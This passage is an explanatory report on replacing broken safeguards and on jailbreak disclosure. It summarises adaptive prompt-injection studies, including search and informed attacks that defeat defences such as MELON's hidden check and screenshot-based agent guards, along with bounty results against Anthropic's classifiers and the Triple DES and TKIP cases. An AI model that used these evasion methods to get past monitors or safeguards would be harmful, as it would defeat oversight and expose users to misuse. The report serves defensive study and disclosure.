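If each repair takes 3 days and a new break appears 30 days after each repair, the safeguard is exposed for 3 of every 33 days, or about 9% of the time. If the next break comes after only 5 days, it is exposed for 3 of every 8 days, or 37.5% of the time. This share depends only on the ratio of the two times, so halving the repair time doesn't reduce exposure if attackers also halve the time they need to find the next break.

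Five days is a plausible figure. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by its first-generation classifiers, which it left unchanged throughout. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight target questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader to tell them when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack. They also had cash prizes as motivation.

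Those prizes gave participants a reason to report what they found, but someone who wants to misuse a model has good reason to keep a jailbreak secret. The owner's records will then understate the share of time the safeguard was exposed. Suppose the records show 30 days between a repair and the next report, followed by a 3-day repair. If an attacker had secretly used the new jailbreak for the last 10 of those 30 days, the safeguard was exposed for 13 days out of 33, or 39% of the time instead of 9%. Jailbreaks that nobody ever reports don't appear in the records, and one of them may still work after a reported jailbreak is repaired. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on the exposed time.

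It does not give a lower bound on harm, because a jailbreak known only to a careful researcher exposes the safeguard without hurting anyone. One that spreads on a public forum may do a lot of damage within an hour. The model is most useful for comparing plans. If the exposed share is already too high according to the owner's records, undisclosed breaks can only raise it, so the owner needs a different design or a less dangerous service.

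### Has a replacement survived informed attackers?

A replacement that has been tested only against old attacks may be no better than the component it replaces. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published the broadest test of this problem, in which they attacked 12 defences of four kinds: instructions added to the prompt, extra training against known attacks, separate filters, and hidden checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

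They used four families of attack:

- **Gradient-based attacks** use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a prompt will bring it closer to the attacker's goal.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model by rewarding it for prompts that get closer to success.
- **Search** has a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attempts.
- **Human attackers**, more than 500 of them, competed for $20,000 in prizes.

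The researchers tested each defence only with the attacks they thought most likely to work, which is reasonable when one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails.

Two of the prompting defences show how misleading a test with fixed attacks can be. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time against both. In one comparison, adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign lowered the success rate of fixed attacks from 5% to 1%, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time without Spotlighting and 99% with it.

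These results varied with the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching, compared with 75% with no defence. The figure of over 95% therefore describes the weaker combinations of model and defence. The researchers expected more computing power to raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

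MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, shows why owners should test defences against attackers who know the design. It runs an agent a second time on a harmless substitute task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions as before. On one model, the search got past MELON 76% of the time without information about the check, and 95% of the time when the researchers gave it full details of the defence. An owner who tested such a defence only against uninformed attackers would overestimate how well it would work once someone described the method in public.

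The 2026 web-agent study used adaptive attacks against defences that inspect screenshots or proposed actions. Zhang and colleagues built 360 attack pages from ten websites, six kinds of pop-up and three goals: to make the agent enter login details, grant a permission or download a file. The pop-ups looked like ordinary notices, and the malicious destination did not appear in the screenshot. A language model given a description of the defence then rewrote each page, with at most ten attempts. On average, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against 10 defences for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also read page elements.

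The average is a poor measure of the effect of adaptation, because the fixed pages already misled undefended agents 89% to 92% of the time and most of the defences hardly changed that. The few defences that had seemed to work are more informative. SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious features in screenshots, held the success rate of the fixed attacks to 15.9% for agents that read page elements, but adaptive attacks succeeded 80.6% of the time. Nearly all its alarms on the fixed pages had come from a check of the image's visual complexity, which the pages failed largely because of their plain borders, an incidental design feature that the attack could change.

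### What attackers with small budgets can do

These studies show that determined attackers can defeat many published defences. They provide less evidence about the people an owner meets most often, who may try a few prompts and give up. Nasr and colleagues say they did not study how hard each defence is to break. Their automated search made up to 800 queries per target and, when attacking a filter, used the filter's confidence score, which most services would not reveal.

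Their figures still give a rough idea of the effort. Among successful searches, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 30 with a filter called Protect AI. The medians leave out failed searches, so they understate the effort somewhat. Even 110 queries take little effort if nobody monitors them. But if the owner investigates accounts after repeated alarms, a defence that doubles the number of attempts needed could make a real difference.

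The human contest gives mixed evidence. In the scenarios used to compare participants with the search, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. But most individual submissions failed. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its extended reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. On another task, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter and 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Different people attempted the two versions, with different skill and persistence, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences.

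The web-agent study is closer to a test of a small budget, since the attacker had ten attempts per page and used an open model with 8 billion parameters. But the agent under attack was the same small model, and a more capable agent might be harder to mislead. An attacker might also need fewer than ten attempts on the intended target. Zhang and colleagues reused their successful pages against two other models without changing them, and the pages still worked between 84% and 95% of the time on average. A limit on attempts per account would not stop someone who had prepared the attack elsewhere.

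An owner comparing replacements should ask testers for success rates at several attempt limits, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, and for the time a skilled person needed. A single success rate for an attacker with ample resources shows whether the defence can fail, but not whether the replacement would take more effort to defeat than the old component did.

### Why Anthropic replaced its first classifiers

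Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of an owner replacing a safety classifier after finding a weakness in its design. They were not among the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and they faced a different test. A prompt injection succeeds if the agent takes one wrong action, while a universal jailbreak has to produce detailed answers to a whole set of questions. The classifiers' better results therefore do not contradict the poor results for those defences.

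*Constitutional Classifiers* describes a safeguard whose first version resisted attack but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. In a two-month bounty programme, 183 active participants who knew the system's architecture spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. Anthropic then built a lighter version that refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than an unguarded model and used 23.7% more compute. The bounty participants had not attacked that version, so their hours were not evidence of its strength, and an owner who adjusts a classifier after testing it has to test it again.

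Cunningham and colleagues later ran a new bounty programme on their own implementation of the first-generation design. Of the 13 high-risk vulnerabilities that participants found, four were universal jailbreaks that answered every target question in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. By the participants' own estimates, these took an average of 27 hours to find. Anthropic replaced the design in stages:

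| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered every target question | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail, though outside experts found some | 0.036% | 27.8 |
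| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The single classifier fixed the missing-question problem but took 50% more compute to run. The two-stage system reduced the compute by using a small classifier to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to a larger one. The final system does the first screening with a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking this system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

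The saving in computing is large, and the owner can easily verify it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that total overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1%. The same post reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this compares different versions measured in different ways. The 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations in which the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. In the like-for-like comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

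The final system had one known vulnerability and the single classifier had two, which are too few to measure how much robustness improved. Even if the first generation's rate had not changed, there would be about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. Anthropic also changed the guarded model, the rewards and half of the target questions between programmes. The stronger reasons for replacement are therefore that the new design removes the known cause of the weakness and costs less.

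A successful jailbreak may also leave the attacker with a less capable model. When Cunningham and colleagues used two of the attacks on a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. They were not very reassured by this, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find another method that reduces accuracy less.

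### Keeping a broken safeguard as one layer

A weak safeguard may still be worth keeping if no replacement has survived serious testing. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are easy to install and can stop some unsophisticated attacks. But they warn that adding more filters does not solve the problem, since their attacks got through even when several filters worked together.

A second layer adds more protection when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's errors overlapped less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' errors did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier worked better than combining two classifiers and used less compute. Even so, errors that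 are independent on a fixed set of attacks may not stay independent when an attacker searches for prompts that defeat both layers at once.

Each layer can also make the system less useful. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks with no filter but only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. PIGuard reduced the adaptive search's success rate from 100% to 71%, while Protect AI reduced it only to 90%. PromptGuard reduced it to 94% and left the agent's performance on ordinary tasks almost unchanged. An owner might keep PromptGuard as a layer for that reason, but should not rely on it to justify a risky use, such as giving an agent access to bank accounts.

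### Can the harm be undone?

That choice is acceptable only if the remaining failures are recoverable. Peng and colleagues similarly consider rapid response inadequate if a single harmful output can directly cause great damage. It works better if an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the owner may notice and repair the break before the attacker finishes. A 3-day repair may interrupt a project that needs weeks of continuous help, but it comes too late if the attacker needs only one working piece of attack code.

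*Constitutional Classifiers* estimates the effect on long projects with a simple model that assumes a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on the most successful participant. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a project would then be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which overstates the safeguard's protection, because a technique that works on one question often works on related ones. The owner also cannot take back answers that the attacker has saved, so for information that could help someone build a weapon, the owner should treat the harm as permanent and restrict access until a repair or replacement passes its tests.

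OpenAI withdrew its detector of AI-written text without replacing it. It had released the detector on 31 January 2023 to help people identify AI-written text falsely presented as human writing. In OpenAI's tests on English text, the detector caught 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones (*New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, 2023). At those rates, a school that ran it on 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI, would flag 52 of the AI-written essays and 72 of the human-written ones, so most of the flagged students would be innocent.

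OpenAI had already set its detector's threshold to keep false positives low, and a higher threshold would have caught even fewer AI-written texts. OpenAI also warned that people could edit AI-written text to avoid detection. It could retrain the detector on successful evasions, but was unsure whether detection would have an advantage in the long run. So the weakness was at least partly inherent, and OpenAI had no better detector to offer. A false accusation of cheating can also do lasting harm, even if the school later withdraws it.

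OpenAI removed the detector on 20 July 2023, less than six months after releasing it, citing its low accuracy. It said it was researching better ways to establish where a text came from. The notice contains no new measurements. OpenAI had published the accuracy figures at release, along with advice not to use the detector as the main basis for a decision, so it could have reached the same conclusion before releasing it. Teachers lost little protection when the detector was withdrawn, since it had missed about three-quarters of the AI-written text in OpenAI's own tests.

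## Handling reports and announcing a retirement

Someone who finds a weakness in a safeguard can tell its owner, publish it, sell it or use it. Security researchers and software companies developed coordinated disclosure to make telling the owner workable. The researcher reports the weakness privately, the owner gets time to fix it, and the two then tell the public. Jailbreaks fit this procedure badly, and in 2026 several leading AI developers had no proper channel for reports about them. If the owner responds to a report by retiring the safeguard, it also has to tell users what to do and by when.

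### Coordinated disclosure step by step

The CERT Coordination Center, in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, divides the process into six phases:

1. Someone discovers the weakness.
2. The finder, or someone acting for the finder, reports it privately to the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the product.
3. The vendor checks that the report is accurate and decides how urgent it is.
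4. The vendor develops and tests a fix or a workaround, and the reporter confirms that it works.
5. The parties publish an advisory that describes the weakness and the remedy.
6. The organisations that run the product install the fix.

Between the report and the advisory, the parties usually observe an embargo, an agreement to keep the weakness secret for a limited time. Without one, attackers could learn about the weakness before users can respond. But an embargo becomes more likely to leak as it gets longer and includes more parties. If each organisation independently has a 2% chance of leaking in any month, the chance of a leak over three months is about 6% with one organisation and 38% with eight. Someone else may also find the weakness in the meantime. If there is evidence that attackers are already using it, the parties should usually publish sooner, since secrecy then mostly keeps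 users uninformed.

A reporter can ask a coordinator for help when a weakness affects several vendors, or when a vendor doesn't reply or disputes the finding. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this work since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. A coordinator finds the right contacts, checks the report, passes it to every affected vendor and helps them agree on a publication date. This also simplifies communication, because one reporter and seven vendors need only 8 links through a coordinator, instead of up to 28 among themselves.

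CERT/CC has applied this process to jailbreaks. In January 2025 it published a note on a jailbreak of one OpenAI model. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked on many companies' models with almost the same wording. The first affected eight services and the second seven. CERT/CC notified five vendors on 6 March, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days' notice and X had 17.

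The published note includes a statement from only one vendor, DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak as "not affected", although the note lists DeepSeek among the services on which that jailbreak worked. CERT/CC got the warning to seven companies and reported that various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it did not name those vendors or describe any test of the changes.

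### Where jailbreaks fit badly

AI developers train their own models and classifiers, so each has to make its own repair even if the same jailbreak works on all of them. With shared software, one patch may fix every affected product. If the first AI developer to finish its repair publishes the technique, it exposes the other developers' users, but waiting for everyone can let one unresponsive company delay publication indefinitely. A coordinator therefore needs a time limit as well as a list of repairs to wait for. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists vendors with incompatible disclosure policies as a known problem, and AI developers' secrecy terms differ a great deal.

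It is also hard to say when a developer has fixed a jailbreak. For example, Anthropic's 99% figure for its Fable 5 repair covers only the technique that Amazon reported. The reporter and the developer could avoid an argument by agreeing at an early stage what counts as a fix, such as a maximum success rate over a stated number of attempts on a stated range of variations. The reporter should then repeat the test. Retesting without explicit permission may be risky, because trying to get harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and companies' legal protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

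Even confirming the original report can be difficult, because a model may behave differently depending on its version, its settings and the product people use it through. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that most asked only for the model's name, or left the other details to an open text box. The forms ranged from 7 questions on one OpenAI form to 53 on a form run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Longer forms give the developer more information but discourage people from reporting.

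The parties may also disagree about whether a jailbreak happened. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X as evidence of a Fable 5 jailbreak. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate one, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. Each side could apply its own definition, and no third party was responsible for testing the claim.

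The proof may also be dangerous. Two files that collide under SHA-1 can prove the break without revealing anything harmful, but the clearest proof that a jailbreak produces weapons information is the information itself. Someone reporting the jailbreak has to send enough for the developer to reproduce the result, preferably with the most harmful parts of the answer removed. With child sexual abuse material, even holding or submitting the evidence may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warned people about this.

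### Reporting channels in 2026

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, reviewed the options for reporting jailbreaks. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for such reports (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). The table combines their findings with the developers' own terms.

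| Channel | Jailbreaks it accepts | Who may report | Secrecy terms | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological questions | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Non-disclosure agreement on prompts, answers, findings and messages | Up to $50,000 |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix | Sliding scale under an internal rubric |
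| Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber programme | Cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None, but reporters agree the publication date with Anthropic | None |
| Google | None in its AI bounty; users can flag answers inside its products | Any user | None that Barton-Cooper and Gleave report | None |
| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | None in its bounty; an email address for model problems | Anyone | None that Barton-Cooper and Gleave report | None |

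The open Fable 5 programme differs most from the others. Anthropic launched it after the June suspension, and it lets reporters give the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic also promised to monitor its main submission channels around the clock and to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic kept much tighter terms for chemical and biological jailbreaks. Another possible reason is Anthropic's argument that publishing software vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. Weapons information has no comparable benefit. This difference may justify keeping dangerous answers secret, but it does not explain why a participant may not mention a jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed.

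The informal channels performed poorly when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. Google's feedback button let them label an answer as unsafe but not explain the method that produced it, and they received no acknowledgement. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. These are one team's experiences, but the xAI report was the kind that a reporting channel most needs to handle.

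Some people report to third parties instead. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, claimed it already had 11 working Fable 5 jailbreaks when the suspension made news. If the claim is right, people outside Anthropic had found many jailbreaks besides the one that led to the suspension.

FLARE-AI is meant to let a researcher report a flaw once and reach everyone affected. Longpre and colleagues designed it with advice from 49 experts and released a demonstration version on 1 July 2026. Its form has six required questions and up to 30 in total. The first questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise, it produces a machine-readable report that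 the reporter can download or send to chosen recipients. The developers decided not to store reports centrally, partly because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a researcher a day or more. However, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from the demonstration version of the new reporting system. One destination is CERT/CC's system. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff can review a report, contact the affected vendors and publish notes with identifiers from the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The link to CERT/CC matters because sending the same report to ten companies does not get them to agree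 on an embargo or a publication date.

Developers can also warn each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement lets them use what they receive only for the safety and security purposes it lists, such as improving safeguards or tests. By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, and the Forum planned to try sharing with other developers.

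Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Both accounts may be right, since the Forum's exchanges are confidential and it has published no figures on how many jailbreaks its members share or how quickly they act on them. The agreement's six participants do not include X, DeepSeek or Mistral AI, all of which received CERT/CC's warning in 2025.

### Who benefits from secrecy

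Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that current non-disclosure agreements protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. They accept that a developer needs time to repair a jailbreak before attackers learn about it, but they object that the restrictions have no end date. A participant in Anthropic's safety bounty needs permission to discuss even a fixed jailbreak, and under both companies' terms it is unclear whether someone may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Outsiders therefore cannot find out how often the safeguards fail or how long the repairs take.

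A jailbreak may remain dangerous after a developer fixes it, because it may work on another company's model or suggest a variation that gets past the fix. That is a good reason to withhold the exact prompts and to let the finder warn the other company, which the current terms may prevent. It doesn't justify hiding the number of successful jailbreaks, their severity or the time each repair took, since attackers could do little with those figures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who test models for jailbreaks and would benefit from more freedom to publish, propose terms along these lines. Researchers would still keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but they could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and could notify governments and other affected developers at any time.

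They also suspect that fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason to ignore reports, because a record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. They note that OpenAI supported a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, then withdrew its support after public criticism. This shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that it or anyone else ignored a report for that reason. The Forum similarly warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, and it advises against rules that would make voluntary sharing trigger a duty to report to regulators.

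When Google launched its AI bounty in October 2025, it left out jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems, although it encouraged people to report them through its products (SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Google argued that a reward programme was the wrong format because such problems need long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as Peng and colleagues did in their rapid-response experiments. But Google is probably right that quick fixes are not enough against attackers who adapt to each repair.

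That argument concerns how to repair a model, though, not whether to accept reports. Researchers working on a long-term solution need to know which attacks succeed, and Google could collect detailed descriptions without paying for them or promising a quick fix. It could also acknowledge each report, ask how the jailbreak works and tell the reporter what happened next, none of which its feedback button does.

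The strongest argument against early publication is that it gives attackers a method while users can do little to protect themselves. This is more serious for a hosted AI model than for much ordinary software, since only the developer can change the model's safeguards. But a developer that ignores private reports makes early publication more likely. Some frustrated researchers publish to force a repair, and others may sell what they found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has warned of a black market if researchers lack legitimate, well-paid channels, yet its open Fable 5 programme pays nothing. A researcher who gets no reply can go to a coordinator and, after a stated period, publish that the weakness exists and which services it affects, but withhold the prompts that exploit it. Customers can then restrict their risky uses, and attackers learn much less than they would from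 a working method.

### What a retirement notice must contain

An advisory about a weakness informs users that a component failed, whereas a retirement notice announces that the owner will stop supporting it. The notice has to give enough detail for each user to work out whether they are affected and what to do. The examples in the table come from an imaginary company retiring a filter for requests to its chatbot.

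| Item | Example | Why users need it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions and uses | Filter 2.0 to 2.4, for chatbot requests; the image filter is unaffected | To find out whether they have to act |
| Reason | Outside testers got past it repeatedly, and retraining did not stop them | To judge how urgent the move is |
| Replacement | Filter 3, with a link to the results of adaptive attacks on it | To check that the move will improve security |
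| Interim measures | From today, the chatbot cannot run code for unverified accounts | To know what protects them now and which features they lose |
| Dates | No new users after 1 April; Filter 2 stops on 30 June | To plan the work |
| Exceptions | Until 30 September, customers may use Filter 2 to re-examine old logs | To avoid keeping it for other purposes |
| Contact | One address for migration problems and another for new attacks | To get help, or to report that the replacement fails |

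The first item needs the most care. A notice that said only "SHA-1 is retired" would wrongly imply that users should stop checking old signatures with it. The reason should state which protection failed and how serious the failure is, but not repeat the method of an attack that still works. If there is no replacement, the notice should say so and tell users to stop the risky activity, so that they don't wait for one.

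CERT/CC's notes are a useful model for both kinds of document. Each has an identifier, dates for its first publication and latest change, a revision number, a separate status for each vendor and a machine-readable copy. Someone responsible for hundreds of products can then search for affected ones automatically and see whether the advice has changed. An owner can prepare much of this in advance. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* has maintainers list the people to inform under embargo and choose message templates when they set up their process.

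AI companies have published short notices that get parts of this right. When Anthropic closed an older channel for reporting security flaws, it named the new programme, stated that the old one no longer accepted reports and promised to finish handling those it had already received. OpenAI similarly announced that testing of GPT-5.5 in its biology bounty would end on 27 July 2026, that only GPT-5.6 would be in scope afterwards, and that earlier applicants did not need to reapply. Both notices cover what happens to work people have already started, which is the most common question about a change.

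In its June announcement about Fable 5, Anthropic explained why it had added a classifier, when the model would return and what would happen to blocked requests. But because it gave no figure for the extra false positives, customers could not estimate how much work the classifier would interrupt. Owners should give that figure for any replacement safeguard and say what kind of traffic they measured it on.

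### Publishing the end date

A published end date gives users a reason to start migrating and time to find money, change contracts and test the replacement. Suppliers can plan to have compatible products ready by then. Without a date, each organisation may wait for the others, since moving first can mean losing compatibility with everyone who has not moved.

Attackers can use an announced retirement date to work out how long the weak component will remain in use. Suppose an attacker needs three months to build an attack. If the component will be retired in four months, the attacker can use the attack for at most one month, but if it will remain for a year, the attacker has up to nine. A distant date can therefore make an attack worth building. A near date can also encourage attackers who are already prepared to act sooner.

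Keeping the retirement date secret usually hurts users more than it helps them. Attackers can often test whether a service still accepts an old algorithm, and can reasonably assume many organisations will be slow to replace it, but users have no comparable way to guess when support will end. NIST plans to end the use of SHA-1 for protecting new data by the end of 2030. Publishing that date gives attackers little they could not have predicted, and agencies and their suppliers need it to plan.

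A developer that hosts its own classifier can replace it for everyone in one step, so announcing the date in advance would save users little work and give attackers a deadline. It can announce the replacement on the day it takes effect, unless customers need time to test for new false positives. When users have to do the migration themselves, the component's owner should publish the retirement date but keep confidential which customers still depend on the old component, because attackers could use that list to find targets.

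## Protecting users until the replacement is ready

People often have to keep using a broken component for months or years because the replacement is not ready or they have not finished switching to it. An interim measure is a control that reduces harm in the meantime. It can limit what an attack achieves, add a second layer of defense, restrict access, increase monitoring for attacks, or suspend the service.

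| What the measure does | Example | Main cost | What should end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits exposure | A cap on the data that one Triple DES key may encrypt | More frequent key changes | A date after which nobody may encrypt with Triple DES |
| Limits exposure | A classifier that also blocks many harmless requests | False positives | A more accurate classifier that passes adaptive testing |
| Adds a second layer | Hybrid key exchange | Larger messages and more code to maintain | Enough confidence in one method to rely on it alone |
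| Restricts access | Verified access to a less guarded AI model | Honest users who cannot qualify lose out | Safeguards good enough for general release |
| Watches more closely | Keeping customers' prompts for 30 days | Less privacy | Evidence that the owner can catch misuse with less data |
| Suspends the service | Withdrawing an AI model | Users lose the service | A repair that passes tests named at the start |

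### The data cap on Triple DES

Triple DES applies an older cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), three times. It encrypts data in 64-bit blocks, whereas its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), uses 128-bit blocks. Web connections with Triple DES combine each block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. If two encrypted blocks under the same key are identical, their combined inputs were identical too, and an eavesdropper can calculate how the two original blocks differ. If they already know one of the originals, they can then work out the other.

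As with hash functions, such collisions become likely surprisingly early. If D is the number of blocks encrypted under one key and N is the number of possible blocks, the chance of at least one collision is about

p = 1 − e^(−D²/2N).

For Triple DES, N is 2^64. After 2^32 blocks, which is 32 GiB of data, the exponent is −1/2 and the chance of a collision is about 39%. After 2^20 blocks, or 8 MiB, the chance is about 2^−25, or 1 in 34 million.

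Cryptographers had known for years that 64-bit block ciphers leak data when encrypted blocks collide, but many engineers dismissed the problem because a single collision reveals only 8 bytes, and only to someone who knows the matching block. Bhargavan and Leurent (2016), in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers*, showed that an attacker could collect enough collisions to steal a login cookie. They made a browser send the same cookie repeatedly over one connection and recovered it after 30.5 hours and 610 GB of traffic. They estimated that the attack, known as Sweet32, would normally need about 785 GB.

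NIST's *Update to Current Use and Deprecation of TDEA* (2017) responded with a plan to cut the data allowed under one Triple DES key from 2^32 blocks to 2^20. It urged users to move to AES as soon as possible and promised a draft timetable with an end date. NIST finalized the lower cap in November 2017.

The cap works because an attacker learns nothing from collisions between blocks encrypted under different keys. Someone who sends 32 GiB must now use 4,096 keys, each with a 2^−25 chance of a collision, so the total chance is about 1 in 8,000 instead of 39%. The drawback is that a connection carrying 32 GiB an hour needs a new key about every 0.9 seconds.

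A looser cap would have protected users much less. Bhargavan and Leurent also attacked OpenVPN, a program that encrypts traffic between networks, when it used another cipher with 64-bit blocks. With no key changes, the attack took about 19 hours. OpenVPN could change keys every hour, but on their fast test connection each key would still encrypt slightly more than 2^32 blocks. They estimated that the attack would then take 32 days, which a patient attacker could manage. With a cap of 2^20 blocks, it would take nearly 300 years at the same traffic rate. Guidance from the International Organization for Standardization had nevertheless described up to 2^32 blocks per key as safe.

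About 1% of browser connections still used Triple DES, and browser makers thought that disabling it would break too many websites, even though nearly every website that supported it also supported something better. Either end of a connection could enforce a limit on how much data it carried, by closing the connection and opening another, so a browser could protect its users without waiting for website owners to act.

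Another option was to offer Triple DES only when a server accepted nothing better. Bhargavan and Leurent recommended this for browsers but warned against relying on it because of downgrade attacks, in which someone who can interfere with a connection makes both ends fall back to an old, weak option that they still support. Several earlier attacks had worked this way. Bhargavan and Leurent concluded that once someone has demonstrated a concrete attack, only complete removal is safe. NIST eventually required removal for new data. Its guidance, by Barker and Roginsky, barred new applications from encrypting with Triple DES in 2019 and existing ones from the end of 2023.

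### TKIP and the limits of old hardware

Sometimes users cannot run the replacement. Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), the first standard for encrypting Wi-Fi traffic, encrypted each packet with the RC4 cipher, using a key made by joining a short, visible number to a fixed secret. In 2001 researchers showed that an eavesdropper could recover the secret from recorded traffic. The long-term replacement used the AES cipher, but much of the Wi-Fi equipment already in use had no hardware for AES and was too slow to run it in software.

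The engineers who wrote the Wi-Fi standard designed the Temporal Key Integrity Protocol (TKIP) for this equipment, and owners could install it as a software update. TKIP kept RC4, which the old hardware could run, but generated a different key for each packet. It also numbered the packets to stop attackers from replaying them and added a check for altered packets. The old processors could run only a weak check, so a network that detected two forgeries within a minute shut down for a minute. This slowed attackers who were trying to guess their way past the check, but it also gave them an easy way to interrupt the network.

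TKIP reached users in 2003, and products with the AES-based replacement followed in 2004. In 2008 Martin Beck and Erik Tews found a way to decrypt short TKIP packets and forge a few others, though not to recover the main key. The IEEE deprecated TKIP in 2012. TKIP worked well as a stopgap because it gave WEP users several years of much better protection without new equipment. Its use should have ended when that equipment wore out, but many new access points offered TKIP alongside AES so that old devices could still connect. This kept TKIP in use on networks whose owners had long since replaced their hardware.

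### Hybrid key exchange and the failure of SIKE

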